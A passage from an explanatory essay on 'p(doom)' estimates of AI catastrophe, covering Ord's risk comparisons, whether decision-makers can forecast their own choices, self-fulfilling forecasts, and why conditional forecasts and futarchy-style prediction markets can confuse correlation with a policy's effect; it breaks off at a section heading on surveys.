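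Ball and Tegmark also gave figures for different outcomes. Ball's 0.01% was for AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark's 90% was for loss of control, and Tegmark had asked whether a permanent *1984* would count as doom. This difference can't explain most of the gap unless Ball thinks AI systems would very probably take control without killing many people, and nothing he said suggests that.

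Shapira is right to the extent that Ball's number is enough to explain why he rejects a ban as protection against takeover. If the risk without regulation is 0.01%, regulation can reduce it by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the benefits lost to a ban would far outweigh that reduction.

But he also predicts the two would have very similar policy ideas if they met halfway, at 25% or 40%, and this is much less certain. Ball thinks licensing AI could be worse for safety and would make tyranny substantially more likely. Suppose he came to believe that the risk of takeover was 30%, and that licensing would reduce it to 20% but raise the risk of tyranny by 15 points. If he considered tyranny two thirds as bad as a takeover, the harm would cancel the benefit, and he would still have no reason to support licensing.

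Some of Ball's objections hardly depend on the risk. He said he wouldn't be particularly worried about the results if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. He expects a real regulator would also hear from unions and threatened industries, and would block useful systems because they might eliminate jobs. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the same interview, Ball said that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years, and that AI-assisted research on bioweapons was obviously a real threat.

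The numbers were most useful for the conversation that followed. Ball said he doubted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or their competitors would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. So part of their disagreement is about whether companies would recognize a dangerous model in time, and people can look for evidence on that.

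Other evidence also suggests that people's p(doom) predicts the policies they favour, at least when their numbers are far apart. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, connects Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone with a strategy he calls "ban or bust". He sides with the philosopher Will MacAskill, who puts the risk at 1–40% and favours many partial measures. This makes sense because a measure that lowers the risk from 20% to 17% is well worth having, but someone who expects a 99% risk without a ban will look for something that removes most of it. The effect may be small when the numbers are closer. One forum user who puts the risk at about 5% thinks that moving to 50% wouldn't change much about policy.

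### Getting attention and starting conversations

Zvi Mowshowitz defended the term p(doom) in an argument with one of its critics at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers. He accepted that it was vague and unsophisticated, but said it was catchy enough to make people think about existential risk, which they ignore by default. The critic agreed that this was good, but replied that people could instead spread other ideas that attract attention, such as METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, or *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

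The graph shows how fast AI is improving, but that pace is compatible with almost any level of danger. A scenario describes one possible future without showing how likely it is. A single number conveys how worried someone is, even to a listener who knows nothing about AI. Another forum user tells ordinary people only that the risk is above 1%, and adds that an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight wouldn't take off.

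Mowshowitz also asked whether prediction markets on elections were bad. The critic said no, because a probability that Trump wins doesn't cause the same confusion. That seems right, but the difference comes from the market's rules, which specify the event, the date and who judges the result. Attaching a definition and a deadline to p(doom) would remove much of the confusion while keeping the single number.

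A sentence such as "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer than a number. The critic answers that listeners know the sentence is vague, but may take "40%" as precise and not notice that they and the speaker have different outcomes in mind. A forum user makes a related complaint, that some experts seem cheerful and describe the risk only as "high", as a climate scientist might, although they think their listener's children will probably die of it. Asking for a number usually reveals this belief, even when the person first objects to the question.

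*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way to start a conversation. Once someone has said how likely they think AI is to kill everyone, the other person can ask why. Hinton's inside view of more than 50% also gives people who have never heard the arguments a reason to examine them, since it is unusual for a founder of a field to regret his life's work and think it could kill everyone. The post does not present his figure as a measurement of the risk, and says that calibration isn't interesting for this purpose.

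### Ranking AI against other dangers

A government or charity that divides money between several dangers has to compare them. For this purpose, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives each danger a single overall probability of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his estimates for nuclear war and the environment.

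| Danger | Ord's estimate | Size compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI that isn't aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | – |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 | 100 times smaller |
| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 | 100 times smaller |
| Other environmental damage | About 1 in 1,000 | 100 times smaller |
| Asteroid strike | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 times smaller |

Nuclear war could still kill billions of people. According to AlterNet, Ord thinks disasters on that scale are more likely than ones that end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation.

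Total probabilities let us compare dangers on the same basis. The estimate for nuclear war already accounts for the treaties and hotlines that make it less likely. Comparing it with the risk from AI in an all-out race would make AI look worse than it should, just as comparing an ordinary driver with a drunk motorcyclist would exaggerate the danger of motorcycles.

Ranking risks by size doesn't show where money does the most good. On Ord's figures, preventing nuclear war altogether would remove 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, and so would reducing the risk from AI by a hundredth. That makes AI look like the better cause, but only if someone knows how to achieve that reduction at a reasonable price.

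Separate totals also leave out how dangers combine. A pandemic might not end humanity by itself, but it could cause a permanent collapse when combined with failures to deal with other risks, as Maheshwari observes in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book.

Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for AI depends on two further judgements. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a 1 in 2 chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If he ignored dangers from weaker systems, he must have put the risk given such agents at about 1 in 5. A reader who now thinks such agents are nearly certain to arrive this century, and changes nothing else, would roughly double Ord's figure.

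The other judgement is that humanity will respond to the dangers, which his total for all of them also assumes. He thought that total would double under business as usual. If the risk from AI doubled too, it would be 1 in 5, still far above the other risks in the table. The ranking therefore depends much less on the assumption about humanity's response than the number itself does.

Giving each danger its own total also makes the ranking easier to update. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, while the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine and a new arms race became possible. The two had been level in 2020, so nuclear war should now rank higher.

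### The conditions that defenders attach

Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". For AI, he argued that even someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 wouldn't be so far from his own 1 in 10. The odds differ by a factor of 11, and a modest amount of evidence could justify moving from one estimate to the other. He also thought that a risk of either size should be a key global priority.

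Others want people to define the number every time they use it. One forum user defines p(doom) as the chance that everyone dies within a generation after superintelligence arrives, and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. Such a definition takes one sentence, and most conversations leave time for that.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends using the number only in conversations with people who are new to the arguments or whose views are unknown. It says two people who know the basics should instead discuss how the world might survive, and what is likely to happen if certain other events come first. The post doesn't recommend spreading the term, because people mean different things by it and may become reluctant to hold a view that differs from the views of people around them.

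Its author also explains a personal estimate of about 80% for the probability of doom. The other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little from the chance that the author is wrong about everything. If the government accounts for 18 of those 20 points, the risk without such a ban is 80/82, or about 98%.

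Shapira's defence depends on how much people disagree. He says that if most people already put the risk between 10% and 90%, he would agree that p(doom) was a "dumb meme" and that arguing over whether 30% or 70% was the better answer would waste a debate.

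## Can people forecast an outcome they help to decide?

Defenders and critics of the single number disagree about whether people can sensibly forecast something they have the power to change. The critic of p(doom) who argued with Mowshowitz at LessOnline said that a probability can be the wrong tool for thinking about one's own actions, and gave the example of whether someone will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. A stranger watching through the window might put the chance at one in a million, but the person in the room can simply decide. People can be right about the future because they have found out how the world works or because they can make their prediction come true, and someone who thinks only as a spectator may forget the second way.

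A forum user replied that a near-zero estimate made sense because the user was alone, typing, and had no plans to speak. The critic accepted this, but said the estimate came from a choice the user had already made. That leaves the harder case of someone who hasn't chosen yet. If nobody can have a probability for an act they are still deciding on, the people with the most influence over AI may be unable to have a p(doom).

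### The thesis that deliberation excludes prediction

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that people deciding what to do should not assign any probability, even 70%, to their own options. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Many philosophers accept the weaker claim that people can't be certain what they will do while they are still deciding.

Their main argument uses bets. By a common definition, someone who would pay at most 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has a 70% credence in rain. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), reconstructs Spohn's argument that this test fails for a person's own acts. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red, and would switch only for a profit of more than £4. If a ticket costs £10 and pays £15 if she orders red, she should buy it and order red, because the profit is £5.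 If another costs £4 and pays £6 if she orders red, she should refuse it, because the profit is only £2. Both tickets cost two thirds of their prize, so if her bets revealed her credence that she will order red, she would want both or neither.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a different bet. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the diner orders the white wine she prefers. She can pay any price up to £10 without losing money, because she can then order white and collect the prize. If her credence equals her betting rate, she must be certain that she will order white. But then ordering red is no longer something she might do, so she has nothing left to decide. To avoid this, Levi says she should have no probability for either order while she is choosing. He calls such a probability a "useless epiphenomenon" because she should be comparing the wines and it doesn't help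 her do that, but he doesn't claim that having one would be contradictory.

Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket and ordering white can be worthwhile together even if buying the ticket alone is not. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to pull out and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate without being sure of pulling out. Similarly, a diner who isn't sure she will order white shouldn't pay £10 for the ticket. Levi replies that she controls both the bet and the order, so such doubts don't arise. If she bets on her order as an outsider would, he says, she has stopped deliberating about it.

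### Why the critics think such credences are possible

Bets are a poor measure of belief whenever the bet changes the outcome. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of his high confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he might lie awake in a panic, and his confidence would drop sharply. He still had a credence before anyone offered him the bet.

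Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid this problem. The diner agrees to trade, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays £10 if she orders red. She has no idea whether she will buy or sell it, so the agreement gives her no reason to order either wine. Suppose her credence that she will order red is 70%. At £7, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At £6, she expects to gain £1 if she buys and lose £1 if she sells, so she should refuse if she wants to guard against the worse case. If so, £7 is the only price she should accept, which reveals her credence of 70%. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will take, so the arrangement would have little practical use.

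Hájek also points out that other people can estimate what a diner will order, and that she has better evidence than they do, including slight inclinations that only she can feel. Someone making a longer decision, such as choosing between two university jobs, might learn that the dean at one has raised the salary by $10,000. It seems natural for them to think they are now more likely to take that job, even though they haven't decided.

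The decision theorist James Joyce goes further and makes such predictions part of deciding. On his account, which Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, a person grows more confident of choosing an option as it comes to look better, and the decision is complete when that confidence reaches certainty. Forming beliefs about the weather this way would be wishful thinking, but beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. Still, Joyce says it is "always fallacious" to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. He also thinks that people are free to ignore evidence about what they are likely to do while they are deciding. Liu and Price conclude that he and Levi disagree mostly about words, such as whether a half-formed intention counts as a belief.

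The critics seem right that a president can have a credence that they will sign a treaty while still deciding whether to sign it. But the part of the thesis that matters for policy is that this credence is not a reason to sign or refuse, and nobody in this debate has shown otherwise.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares two runners who hope to run a marathon. The first has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions, so she has roughly a 30% chance of sticking to her training. The second is disciplined, but has to enter a lottery for a place in the race and has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her 30% as luck, as the second does, because sticking to the training is up to her, and thinking of it as luck could make her fail.

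A person's record is still useful. A smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange support and avoid trying at a stressful time. Similarly, a government that knows countries often break treaties has reason to spend more on verification. That government would be wrong to conclude that a treaty is unlikely and therefore not worth negotiating.

### A head of government and a private citizen

The thesis covers only the choice a person is making now. Levi accepts that people can forecast what others will do, and what they themselves will do in decisions they haven't started making. A president who will consider a treaty next year can estimate today how likely they are to sign it, and voters can estimate this at any time.

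However, as Rabinowicz explains in a note, the thesis also extends to any event whose probability depends on the choice. If A is the act and E is the event, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Suppose a ruler alone decides whether AI companies race or slow down, and shares Ann's estimates of a 35% risk if they race and 5% if they slow down. If the ruler states a p(doom) of 20%, they must think the chance that they will choose to slow the companies down is (20 − 35) / (5 − 35), or 50%. A ruler who follows Levi has no probability for that choice, and so can't have a p(doom) either. They can say only that the risk will be 5% or 35%, depending on what they do.

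No real leader has that much power. Suppose a head of government who pushes for a slowdown raises its chance from 30% to 70%. The risk is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 35% = 14%

if the leader pushes, and 26% if not. Each of these figures already includes a forecast of what companies and other governments will do.

| Who is deciding | Risk if they push for a slowdown | Risk if they don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
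| A ruler who could settle it alone | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| A head of government | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| A private citizen | 20% | 20.000001% | 0.000001 points |

The head of government, like the health minister who can order a lockdown, needs the two separate figures. For the citizen, 20% is accurate enough for any purpose, even if she refuses to assign a probability to her own choice. Kokotajlo's comparison with forecasting a war works for most people because, like soldiers rather than generals, they have little influence on the outcome.

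Nielsen's objection, that the outcome depends on choices people can make, treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Hájek thinks the thesis that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it is especially implausible for groups, which can also deliberate. Members of a cabinet can debate a treaty while privately estimating how the vote will go. Humanity has no such body to decide for it, so forecasting what it will do is more like forecasting an election than predicting one's own next word.

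### Whether one person's choice is linked to many others

One forum user used to say that it made no sense to give a probability that depended on their own actions. Others would ask whether the user really thought they could personally change the chance that the world ends by more than a couple of per cent, and the user admitted that this was a pretty good reply. Another user estimated that the risk differs by less than 0.01 percentage points between their own best and worst future choices. That user thinks international action would lower the risk a lot, but that one person can hardly change whether such action happens.

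A person's influence on the outcome can be too small to affect a forecast and still be worth using. By Gowers's arithmetic, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, which is an enormous amount of good for one person to do.

Some people answer that this way of counting makes individuals look less powerful than they are, because their choices are linked. Someone deciding whether to vote can expect people who think like them to decide the same way, so in a sense the voter is deciding for the whole group. Suppose Priya, an engineer at an AI company, is considering whether to refuse to work on a dangerous project. Her 1,000 colleagues won't hear what she did, but they reason much as she does, so she thinks each has a 12% chance of refusing if she refuses and a 10% chance if she doesn't. She should therefore expect 20 more colleagues to refuse if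 she does. If each refusal lowers the risk of doom by 0.001 percentage points, her refusal is evidence for a total reduction of 0.021 points, although it causes only 0.001 of that.

Decision theorists disagree about whether she should count those other 20. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her refusal causes, which is 0.001 points. Under evidential decision theory, she also counts what her refusal is evidence of, which brings the total to 0.021 points. Even the larger figure hardly changes a p(doom) of 20%. Priya's choice would have to be far more strongly linked to other people's choices for her to resemble a head of government, and people who face similar arguments often choose differently. For example, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Hubinger was still leading a team there when he wrote in support of Coxon's warning.

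Strong links would also make the thesis harder to accept. Hájek imagines a man who believes his twin will choose whatever he chooses. Under the thesis, he can't have a credence about his twin's choice either. If Priya believed her colleagues would all choose as she did, she couldn't forecast what her company would do while she was deciding what to do herself.

Another participant argued that fewer people will be able to affect the outcome if AI progress speeds up mainly inside companies, where the public sees little of it. Most people's forecasts would then be easier to separate from their own choices, but the objection to a single number would apply more strongly to the few still in charge.

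### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The critic of p(doom) imagines a husband telling his wife that he thinks there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may take this to mean that he doesn't believe in the marriage, and reply that she now puts the chance at 14%. He raises his own estimate in response, and they keep going higher until they divorce. He could have asked her whether she also wanted to stay married. If she had said yes, that would have settled much of what he was trying to forecast.

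Something similar can happen between countries. Suppose two countries have agreed to pause AI development, and each will keep to the pause only if it expects the other to. Both trust the same forecasting institute. If the institute publishes a chance above 50% that the pause will hold, the countries relax and it holds 90% of the time. If the institute publishes 50% or less, they prepare to race and it holds only 10% of the time. With a 5% risk of doom if the pause holds and 35% if it fails, the possible results are:

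| Published chance that the pause holds | Actual chance | p(doom) | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 8% | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 8% | No |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | Yes |

If g(f) is the actual probability of an outcome after people hear a forecast f, the forecast is accurate only when g(f) = f. Here both 90% and 10% satisfy that equation. The institute can't choose between them by doing more research on AI or the two countries, because either would be accurate once published. It should therefore publish 90%, which leaves everyone much safer.

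That doesn't justify optimistic forecasts in general. If one country had already decided to race, the 90% forecast would be false, and the country that believed it would be caught unprepared. One forum user describes a school football captain whose team is playing top professionals. The captain should try hard to win but would be foolish to expect it.

Warnings can instead reduce the risk they describe, as Pichai hopes they will. Suppose people become more careful when they hear a higher number, so that publishing a p(doom) of f (anything up to 40%) leaves an actual risk of 40% − f. Publishing 40% would reduce the risk to zero, while publishing zero would leave it at 40%. The forecast would match the actual risk only at 20%. A forecaster who published 40% would be badly wrong but would have done the most good, so the absence of a disaster wouldn't prove that the warning was foolish.

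Sometimes no announced prediction can be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a person who sees a prediction of what they will do and sets out to falsify it. Even a predictor with full information about that person couldn't show them a correct prediction, but might write one down and keep it in a sealed envelope.

In all these cases, a forecast affects the outcome only if people hear it and act on it. A guest at a dinner party who puts the probability of doom at 20% has almost no effect on the outcome, so leaders whose rivals are listening have the most reason to be careful.

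### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have had a similar argument. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The researchers who produced them used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and declined to call any scenario the most likely.

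The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess the likeliest. They thought emissions depended on social choices, which can't be given probabilities the way physical quantities can.

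Schneider was right that leaving the probabilities out wouldn't stop people from using them. In the same month as the reply, other climate scientists published projections of warming that needed a probability for each scenario, so they treated 35 scenarios as equally likely. As with the list of explanations for the alien starship, equal weights make the answer depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If 10 of the 35 scenarios had high emissions, high emissions would get a probability of 29%. Splitting each of those 10 into two similar versions would raise the probability to 44% (20 out of 45), with no new evidence.

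Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that such a probability is little use to the governments whose decisions determine emissions. Those governments need an estimate for each course of action. In *Probabilistic assessment of “dangerous” climate change and emissions pathways* (2005), Schneider and Mastrandrea later estimated how likely different emissions pathways were to avoid dangerous levels of climate change, without having to estimate how likely governments were to choose each pathway.

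But a coastal city deciding how high to build a sea wall is in the same position as the hospital manager renting beds. It has almost no influence on global emissions, so its engineers need a probability for each pathway as well as an estimate of how much the sea would rise under it.

Climate is an imperfect comparison for AI because climate scientists can use physics and past records to test their estimates of how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how likely doom would be under a given AI policy, so a forecaster who assumes a particular policy still faces most of the difficulty.

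## Does a conditional estimate show what a policy would do?

An estimate of the risk from AI "with a treaty" can mislead readers about what the treaty would do. Governments are probably more likely to sign a treaty if something has frightened them, so the futures with a treaty may be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to it. Similarly, patients in intensive care are far more likely to die than patients on ordinary wards because doctors send the sickest patients there.

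The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes observing a policy from imposing it. P(doom | treaty) is the probability of doom in the futures where a treaty happens, whatever brought it about. P(doom | do(treaty)) is the probability of doom if someone imposed a treaty on the world as it is. The treaty's estimated effect is the difference between P(doom | do(treaty)) and P(doom | do(no treaty)). A government deciding whether to sign needs these last two probabilities, but if it asks a forecaster for the risk "given a treaty", it may get P(doom | treaty) instead.

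### A treaty that looks harmful

Suppose that aligning superintelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, early failures alarm governments, which often sign a treaty. If it is easy, governments rarely sign one.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is so | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of doom without a treaty | 60% | 5% |
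| Risk of doom with a treaty | 30% | 2% |

The treaty at least halves the risk in both cases. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, and 30 of those 35 points come from the hard case. So if governments sign, the chance that alignment is hard is 30/35, or about 86%. If they don't, it is 20/65, or about 31%. The conditional estimates are therefore

P(doom | treaty) = 0.86 × 30% + 0.14 × 2% ≈ 26%

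P(doom | no treaty) = 0.31 × 60% + 0.69 × 5% ≈ 22%,

and the treaty seems to add four points of risk. But signing a treaty doesn't make alignment any harder. If someone imposed one, the chance of the hard case would stay at 50%:

P(doom | do(treaty)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

P(doom | do(no treaty)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%.

Imposing the treaty removes 16.5 points.

The 26% and 22% still correctly show how this forecaster should update on whether governments signed. Her p(doom) is about 23%, and if she learned that they had signed, she should raise it to 26%, because their signing is evidence that alignment is hard. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional forecasts in this way to find events that would be informative about AI risk.

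Conditional estimates can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose half of possible futures have careful governments and a 10% risk, and half have reckless ones and a 40% risk. Careful governments sign a treaty 80% of the time and reckless ones 20% of the time, but the treaty has no effect on the risk. The risk is then 16% in futures with a treaty and 34% in futures without one, so the treaty appears to reduce risk by 18 points. Some of the 68-point difference between Greenblatt's Plans A and E could arise the same way.

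FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* includes a forecast by the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on frontier AI training that US legislators might impose before the end of 2026. The model estimated a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing over $1 billion of damage if they imposed the pause, and 8% if they didn't. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that Congress would change course so suddenly only after some shock, which would also make the damage likely. The damaging event could even be the shock, since the question as quoted didn't require the pause to come first. At a workshop on AI policy held by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, one group also imagined a pause that followed a disaster, in this case terrorists using AI to blackmail politicians in several countries.

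FutureSearch considers the 62% a well-reasoned conditional forecast but "worse than useless" to a policymaker, who would naturally read it as a warning against the pause.

### Prediction markets with conditions attached

A conditional prediction market has the same fault. People bet on an outcome, but the bets count only if some condition holds, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. (A bet on extinction could never pay out, so a market on AI would have to use a smaller disaster.)

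*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a play-money market from 2022. Traders put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the traders probably expected NATO and Russian aircraft to clash. But declaring the zone would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might then have sent tanks. The prices fit either explanation. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), made the same criticism in Pearl's notation. In its example, Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States both depend on whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea.

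This matters a great deal to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who has proposed a system he calls futarchy, in which governments would choose policies by comparing such markets. The slides for his old talk *Conditional Markets* already list "decision selection bias" among the difficulties.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson answers that the conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision depends on information that the market prices lack. He therefore argues that either the market should make the decision, or the decision-makers should trade and so reveal what they know. Traders should also know exactly when the decision will be made.

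The treaty example shows why this can work. Suppose governments are about to sign because of new evidence about alignment, and the forecaster has seen the same evidence. She already gives the hard case an 86% chance, whether or not they sign. If they sign, the risk is 26%, as before. If something stops them at the last minute, the risk is 0.86 × 60% + 0.14 × 5%, or about 52%, so she can see that the treaty halves it. The 22% was the wrong comparison because it came from futures in which governments had less to fear.

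But this estimate comes very late. A charity deciding whether to spend five years campaigning for a treaty can't wait until the week of the signing.

### Whether letting the market decide removes the problem

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices can mislead even if the market makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade tickets that pay $1 for heads, then someone flips the coin with the more expensive tickets and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a ticket on coin B. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. If they find out that it always lands heads, her ticket will pay $1.

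Someone then ran the coin market with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the end. Until then, the traders priced B well above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to traders learning something new after they set prices and before the market decides. If nobody knows when the best moment to decide will come, he would hold a new market just before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

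Dynomight proves that no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe if low prices cancel the bets. Even if two traders disagree completely about what would have happened in the cancelled cases, they should pay the same for a ticket because both would get a refund.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives a less artificial example. Someone proposes a giant bronze bull for Times Square, at a cost of half a billion dollars. The bull would waste money, but traders assume that the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. They therefore expect people to be better off in futures with the bull, so the market approves it. The traders' shared belief about what approval means is enough to produce this result, even if nobody outside the market has secret information. A useful bailout could be rejected for the opposite reason, since its approval would suggest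 that a crisis was near. An AI treaty seems closer to the bailout, because its approval could suggest that the danger from AI was high.

The bias shrinks if every trader already knows the state of the economy, as the post concedes. The post's evidence from real companies is also weak. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like new car features, conditional on Ford testing them, and the prices for weaker ideas were much too high. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only good ideas. But the study of those markets may have counted some cancelled bets as failures, which would produce the same pattern.

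A decision made at random can't depend on hidden information, so several writers propose making some decisions at random. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals a market has accepted, which should give good estimates of what happens without them. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes counting bets only in the 0.1% of cases where the policy is chosen at random. In all other cases, the decision-maker can use the prices freely.

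That would give causal estimates, but traders would get a refund 999 times out of 1,000, so the rewards would have to be about 1,000 times larger to make research worthwhile. The post proposes funding them with a kind of insurance. Because payouts would be so rare, a rich company might also be able to push up the price of the policy it wanted at little risk. And the scheme works only for people who agree to it. One commenter who feared a lawsuit from Apple pointed out that Apple wouldn't let a random draw decide whether to sue.

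No government will decide at random whether to sign an AI treaty. The nearest substitute for a random decision is a market Hanson proposed for elections, in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the result is mostly luck. The same could be done with a legislature's vote on a treaty. But close votes are rare, and a treaty that barely passed might be weaker than one with broad support.

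### Conditions that are vague or keep changing

Even P(doom | do(policy)) has no definite value if the policy isn't clearly defined. Christiano's "no effort" condition is hard to define because AI companies would do some of the relevant work anyway for commercial reasons. "No effort" is much clearer for other dangers. With an asteroid, it means that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. With climate change, a power company can burn coal without caring about the temperature.

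In 2023 a reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day and nobody replaced them. This is a much better question because it specifies the people, the date and what they do. It is also about an imposed change, since the difficulty of alignment doesn't cause them to quit. Christiano replied that his estimates had little to do with current alignment research.

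"With present techniques" is a condition whose meaning changes over time. The words referred to different techniques in 2023 and 2026, so a person who repeats an old estimate may unintentionally apply it to new systems. The objection that this condition overstates the risk can also be put in numbers. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 60% with present techniques and 20% with the ones that will replace them, and there is a 25% chance that someone builds it before the change. The risk from superintelligence is then

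0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%,

half of what the first figure suggests.

Hidden causes can also be a problem with this condition. If present techniques turn out to be enough for superintelligence, it has probably arrived sooner than most people expected, and governments have had less time to prepare. Part of the 60% may come from that lack of time. If so, a company that switched to better techniques but kept the same schedule would reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two figures.

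### What it costs to repair the question

A first step is to say who acts, by when, and what makes them act. "If there is an AI treaty" could become "if the United States and China ratify a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs by the end of 2028, after ordinary negotiations and with no AI disaster beforehand". This rules out the shock that dominated the forecast about a pause. The forecaster should also count only harm that happens after the treaty, because otherwise an earlier disaster could still count against the treaty.

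A condition this narrow covers few possible futures. Anyone who thinks a treaty is most likely to follow a disaster will need a second estimate for that case, and perhaps a third for a treaty that only one side ratifies. Other hidden causes can also remain after a disaster is ruled out. For example, governments that sign a treaty without a disaster may be unusually cooperative, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is.

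The deadline distorts the no-treaty side of the comparison, because "no treaty by the end of 2028" includes futures with a treaty in 2029. If a treaty lowers the risk by 16 percentage points whenever it comes, and half of the futures that miss the deadline get one a year later, the comparison would show a benefit of only 8 points. Asking about futures that never have a treaty avoids this, but that alternative is less realistic for a government that could try again the next year.

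Forecasters can instead hold the difficulty of alignment fixed, as one participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread preferred. In the treaty example, they would report that a treaty lowers the risk by 30 points if alignment is hard and by 3 if it is easy. Readers could then average the two, weighted by how likely they think it is that alignment is hard. This method requires forecasters to estimate more numbers and people to agree on a definition of "hard". If "hard" covers everything from difficult to hopeless, and governments sign mostly when the problem looks hopeless, the estimate for that category has the same bias.

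Dynomight, who dislikes the method of holding other factors fixed, says it requires controlling for everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, but nothing that the policy itself changes. Someone who held fixed how fast companies develop AI might wrongly conclude that a treaty achieves nothing, because a treaty works by slowing that development.

The most direct fix is to ask for an estimate of the policy's effect. FutureSearch has its AI forecaster imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, shortly before the decision, and forecast the outcome separately under each option. The forecast allows for other people's reactions, such as donors who follow a large grant with their own. An effect estimate can include these reactions and still hold other things equal, as long as it holds equal only the things the decision can't change.

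FutureSearch limits the method to decisions that meet four conditions: one specific person decides, that person supplies the relevant background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A foundation's decision whether to fund a safety project meets all of them. A pause or a treaty fails most of them, since it depends on many politicians, it may take years, and a government can later reverse it. FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed its own example, the legislative pause.

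Nobody can fully check an estimate of a policy's effect against events. If a treaty happens, people can see whether doom follows, but not what would have happened without the treaty. FutureSearch cites its forecaster's record, but a record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the forecaster's causal answers are right. FutureSearch judges those answers partly by reading the reasoning behind them, which is often the only way to assess an untried policy's effect.

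Asking for the conditional estimates as well can make that reasoning easier to examine. Someone could, without contradiction, put the risk at 62% with a pause and 8% without one, and also say that imposing a pause would lower the risk by two percentage points. A listener who heard all three numbers would know to ask what that person expected to cause the pause.

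## What surveys and forecasting studies show

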